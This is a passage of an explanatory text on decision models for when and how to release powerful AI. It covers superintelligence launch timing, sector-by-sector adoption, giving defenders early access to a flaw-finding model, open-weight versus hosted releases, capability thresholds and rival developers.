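In Bostrom's basic model, the planned launch date stays the same as time passes. The planner launches when the risk falls to 18.6%, a level that depends on death rates and the speed of safety progress, neither of which changes from year to year. A planner who starts at a risk of 50% plans to wait 9.4 years. Three years later, the risk is 36.5% and the formula gives a further wait of 6.4 years, for the same total.

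The launch date keeps moving if the risk fails to fall as predicted. If the risk is estimated at 50% each time, each calculation gives a further wait of 9.4 years. In that case, the planner has entered a progress rate of 10% when the true rate is zero. Correcting the rate to zero leads to an immediate launch in this model, or to no launch at all if F is 136,000.

A change of decision makers can also cause repeated delay. Bostrom suggests that each new group in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Someone with a constant 0.1% annual risk of death would wait 50 years, until the launch risk fell to about 0.27%. Because the risk of death actually rises with age, that person would probably expect to launch sooner. But if they hand over to someone as young as they were at the start, the successor waits again. The first planner should therefore draw the successor's choice as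 a chance node.

Bostrom also mentions people who discount the immediate future very steeply. They may choose to delay again each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about cases with a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

### Launching to survive

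In a model published in 2021, Binder considers only humanity's chance of survival. According to Bostrom's summary, the model compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk that accumulates while humanity waits. The options are again to launch or wait. Extinction, the unrecoverable outcome, has a value of 0, and a successful launch has a value of 1.

Let b be the yearly rate of extinction from other causes. The chance of surviving until the launch and through it is

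e^(−bt) × (1 − P).

Waiting improves this product as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first one shrinks. The planner should therefore launch when the chance of a safe launch is rising at the proportional rate b. If safety work reduces P at a rate r, this happens at

P = b / (b + r).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk P falls by 10% a year, the planner launches when P falls to 0.94%. This takes about 38 years if P starts at 50%.

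This is almost Bostrom's rule, with the risk of extinction in place of each person's risk of death. In his model, individuals die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction, so he accepts a launch risk about twenty times as high. A government that feared for its own survival and assumed a background risk of 1% a year would launch at a P of 8.7%, after less than 17 years. Safety improvements could therefore lead such a government to launch while the risk was still too high for everyone else.

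Never launching is the worst plan in this model, because a constant background risk makes eventual extinction certain. The conclusion would change if humanity could reduce that risk by other means.

### Adopting AI one sector at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model how an economy adopts a new technology such as generative AI. Each sector can use the old technology or the new one at any time. The new one produces more and improves faster, but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors using it can't switch back and will go on doing damage permanently.

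A planner should adopt the new technology in a sector only if the extra output now exceeds

μ × λ × η × (lost output + net damage).

Here μ is the probability that the disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the discounted value of the old technology's lost output and of all future damage in excess of the new technology's output. The loss from the unrecoverable outcome is therefore finite as long as the discount rate is higher than the technology's growth rate.

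Suppose a sector's annual output starts at 1 with the old technology and grows at 2% a year, while with the new technology it starts at 1.2 and grows at 3%. The discount rate is 5%, λ is 10% and η is one half. If the damage after a disaster would equal the new technology's output, the sector should adopt the new technology when μ is below 12%. If the damage would be twice that output, μ must be below 4.3%.

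Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If it initially puts the chance of disaster at 20%, its estimate falls below 12% after about six years and below 4.3% after about 17, even if the new technology gains no further advantage. The less dangerous sector should therefore adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up only once a disaster has become unlikely.

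They also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, the second threshold falls from 4.3% to 2.6%. The possible damage grows with the technology, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come. This result relies on their assumption that damage rises in proportion to capability. They also assume that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, which Gans disputes.

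Firms tend to adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the release example, a developer that bears 5% of a loss of 10,000 would count the loss as 500. Releasing at once would then be worth 88 to the developer and testing first would be worth 82.2, although testing is clearly better for everyone together. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector can correct this. If such taxes are not feasible, it may help to ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

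### Giving defenders a head start

The models so far have one planner. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds an opponent. An AI developer has a system that can find flaws in software, which helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. The developer can release it to everyone, give it to defenders first for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides.

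Once the developer has chosen, a defender and an attacker compete for 48 weeks. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can either detect the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and the probability that the step succeeds depends on that side's AI model.

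Backward induction still works, with one change. Both sides choose at the same time in each possible situation, so the analyst makes a table of the possible pairs of actions instead of simply taking the highest value. From this table, the analyst finds the best result the defender can guarantee against the attacker's best response, if either side may randomize, and uses that value to solve the previous week. The developer then subtracts the loss from delay for each length of head start and compares the results.

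Landolt and colleagues estimated the success probabilities rather than measuring them. They had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who based their estimates on test results and each model's documentation. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31% a week for detecting a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates were 22% for detecting a flaw and 14% for building an exploit.

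Most of the result follows from these figures. For a single flaw, the average number of weeks a step takes is 1 divided by the step's weekly probability. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about 7 weeks on average, while the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, so the defender usually ships the patch first.

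Giving both sides better models does not help the defender much. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's expected result improved only from −13.79 to −13.22, while attacks became more frequent. With two flaws to repair, the best choice for Mythos Preview was a head start of 24 weeks. This improved the defender's result by 3.48 compared with a public release, while the developer lost 1.2 from the delay. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

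The direction of this result is more credible than the figure of 168 days. With only one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues did not base the cost of delay on data, and they set it within the range where a limited head start is worthwhile. Five roles played by the same AI model may share its mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the defender sees everything the attacker does, which makes defence look easier. It leaves out rival developers and any leak to attackers during the head start.

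The loss from an attack is also finite and modest, because damage builds up week by week at a rate that falls as users install the patch. The method can therefore compare ways to release a model with dangerous uses, but it does not cover a single misuse that causes permanent catastrophe.

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues say that their game helps explain such programmes, though this doesn't show that Anthropic made its decision in the same way. On a decision tree, early access can reveal a danger, as a trial does, and can also reduce the harm that a later public release could do, as Mozilla's repairs did.

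### Models that can be withdrawn and weights that cannot

A developer who hosts a model on its own computers can still restrict it or switch it off after release. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, removes that later decision node, because anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and continue to use it.

Suppose the harm from a flawed model builds up over time and reaches 10,000 if nobody stops it. A developer who hosts the model and switches it off after 5% of the harm has occurred loses only 500. With a 2% chance of a flaw, releasing the hosted model at once has an expected value of 98 − 10 = 88, while publishing the weights has an expected value of −102. Testing first would be worth 82.2, so in this case a developer who hosts the model does better to skip the test.

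The advantage depends on the developer noticing the harm. If the developer notices it only half of the time, the average loss from a flawed model is 5,250, and releasing the hosted model at once is worth −7, while testing first is worth 72.7. If a single use is enough to cause the full loss, a hosted model is as dangerous as a published one.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. The release would be irreversible because, as chief executive Sam Altman pointed out, nobody can take weights back once they are public. Before publishing the weights in August, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

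Tests of this kind suit a release without a later decision node. An ordinary test shows how a model behaves with its safeguards, but people who download the weights can retrain it, so the developer needs to know how much harm the altered model could do. Even a careful search for the worst case covers only the training methods and tools that the testers tried, while other people can keep improving the published model for years.

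### Thresholds instead of expected values

Developers' published rules look different from these models. As Landolt and colleagues describe them, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability thresholds. If an AI system reaches one, the developer must either add safeguards before deploying it or withhold it.

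Such a rule resembles the plan to test a model and release it only if it passes. That plan is best over a wide range of losses, so a developer can follow it without assigning an exact loss to catastrophe. Outsiders can also check a threshold more easily than an expected value, which a developer could adjust by changing a single utility.

But a capability threshold does not limit risk, because a highly capable model may be safe with good safeguards, and a less capable one may be dangerous if millions of people use it carelessly. To decide on a release, someone still has to estimate the probability and severity of harm and decide how much is acceptable. Limiting each model's risk also does not limit the total risk over many releases, and if the total were limited, the developer could not judge each branch of the decision tree separately.

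In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that established risk management begins by setting criteria for acceptable risk. Analysts then estimate the likelihood and consequences of harm and compare them with those criteria. Most AI standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and the researchers find that newer safety practices often don't fit the established process. The areas where they identify open problems include risk acceptance and deployment decisions.

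A safety case can supply part of what is missing. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the release example, a safety case would have to show that the chance of a flaw is below 0.99% for a loss of 10,000, or below about 0.001% for a loss of 10 million. The same evidence could therefore be enough for the smaller loss and far too weak for the larger one, so a safety case that does not state the acceptable risk cannot settle whether to release the system.

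Landolt and colleagues raise the separate objection that thresholds determine whether to deploy a model but not when. Even when a model meets the conditions for release, it can do less harm if defenders get it some weeks before everyone else.

### What rivals change

Suppose the developer in the release example has a rival with a similar model, which also has a 2% chance of a flaw, and the rival does not test it. If a flawed release by either company does irreparable harm to everyone, and the developer counts all of that harm, the expected harm from the rival's release is 200. How this affects the developer's plan depends on what makes the rival release.

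| Plan | No rival | Rival releases in any case | Rival releases only if the developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | −102 | −302 | −102 |
| Test, release only after a pass | 63.2 | −136.8 | 40 |
| Hold at once | 0 | −200 | −200 |

If a rival will release regardless of what the developer does, every plan is worse by 200 and the ranking stays the same. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is therefore no reason to release a dangerous model, unless delay also harms the developer in some other way. In the last column, the developer's release prevents the rival's, so releasing at once becomes better than holding. Testing is still the best plan, because a developer who tests holds only in the 11.6% of cases where the test raises a flag.

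But testing takes time, and the rival may release first. Suppose the developer then earns nothing from its own model and still faces the 200. In the case shown in the last column, testing is better than releasing at once as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 58%. A developer with a long lead has time for a thorough test, but one that is only a few weeks ahead may not.

A front-runner can use its lead to take extra precautions, which Bostrom calls "burning lead". He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that whoever leads now is only a few months ahead, which limits how much such a pause can improve safety.

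A government moratorium can last longer, but may continue after it stops being useful. If it exempts national security, it may move the work into military programmes. An international agreement could hold back rivals in other countries too, though some might cheat. Bostrom also worries that computing hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. An analyst who expects any of this should draw it as further branches after the decision to hold.

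If an agreement stops the rival from releasing, the developer moves from the last column of the table to the first. The value of holding then rises from −200 to 0, and the value of testing from 40 to 63.2. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might manage a limited agreement of this kind if their projects were equally advanced. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.
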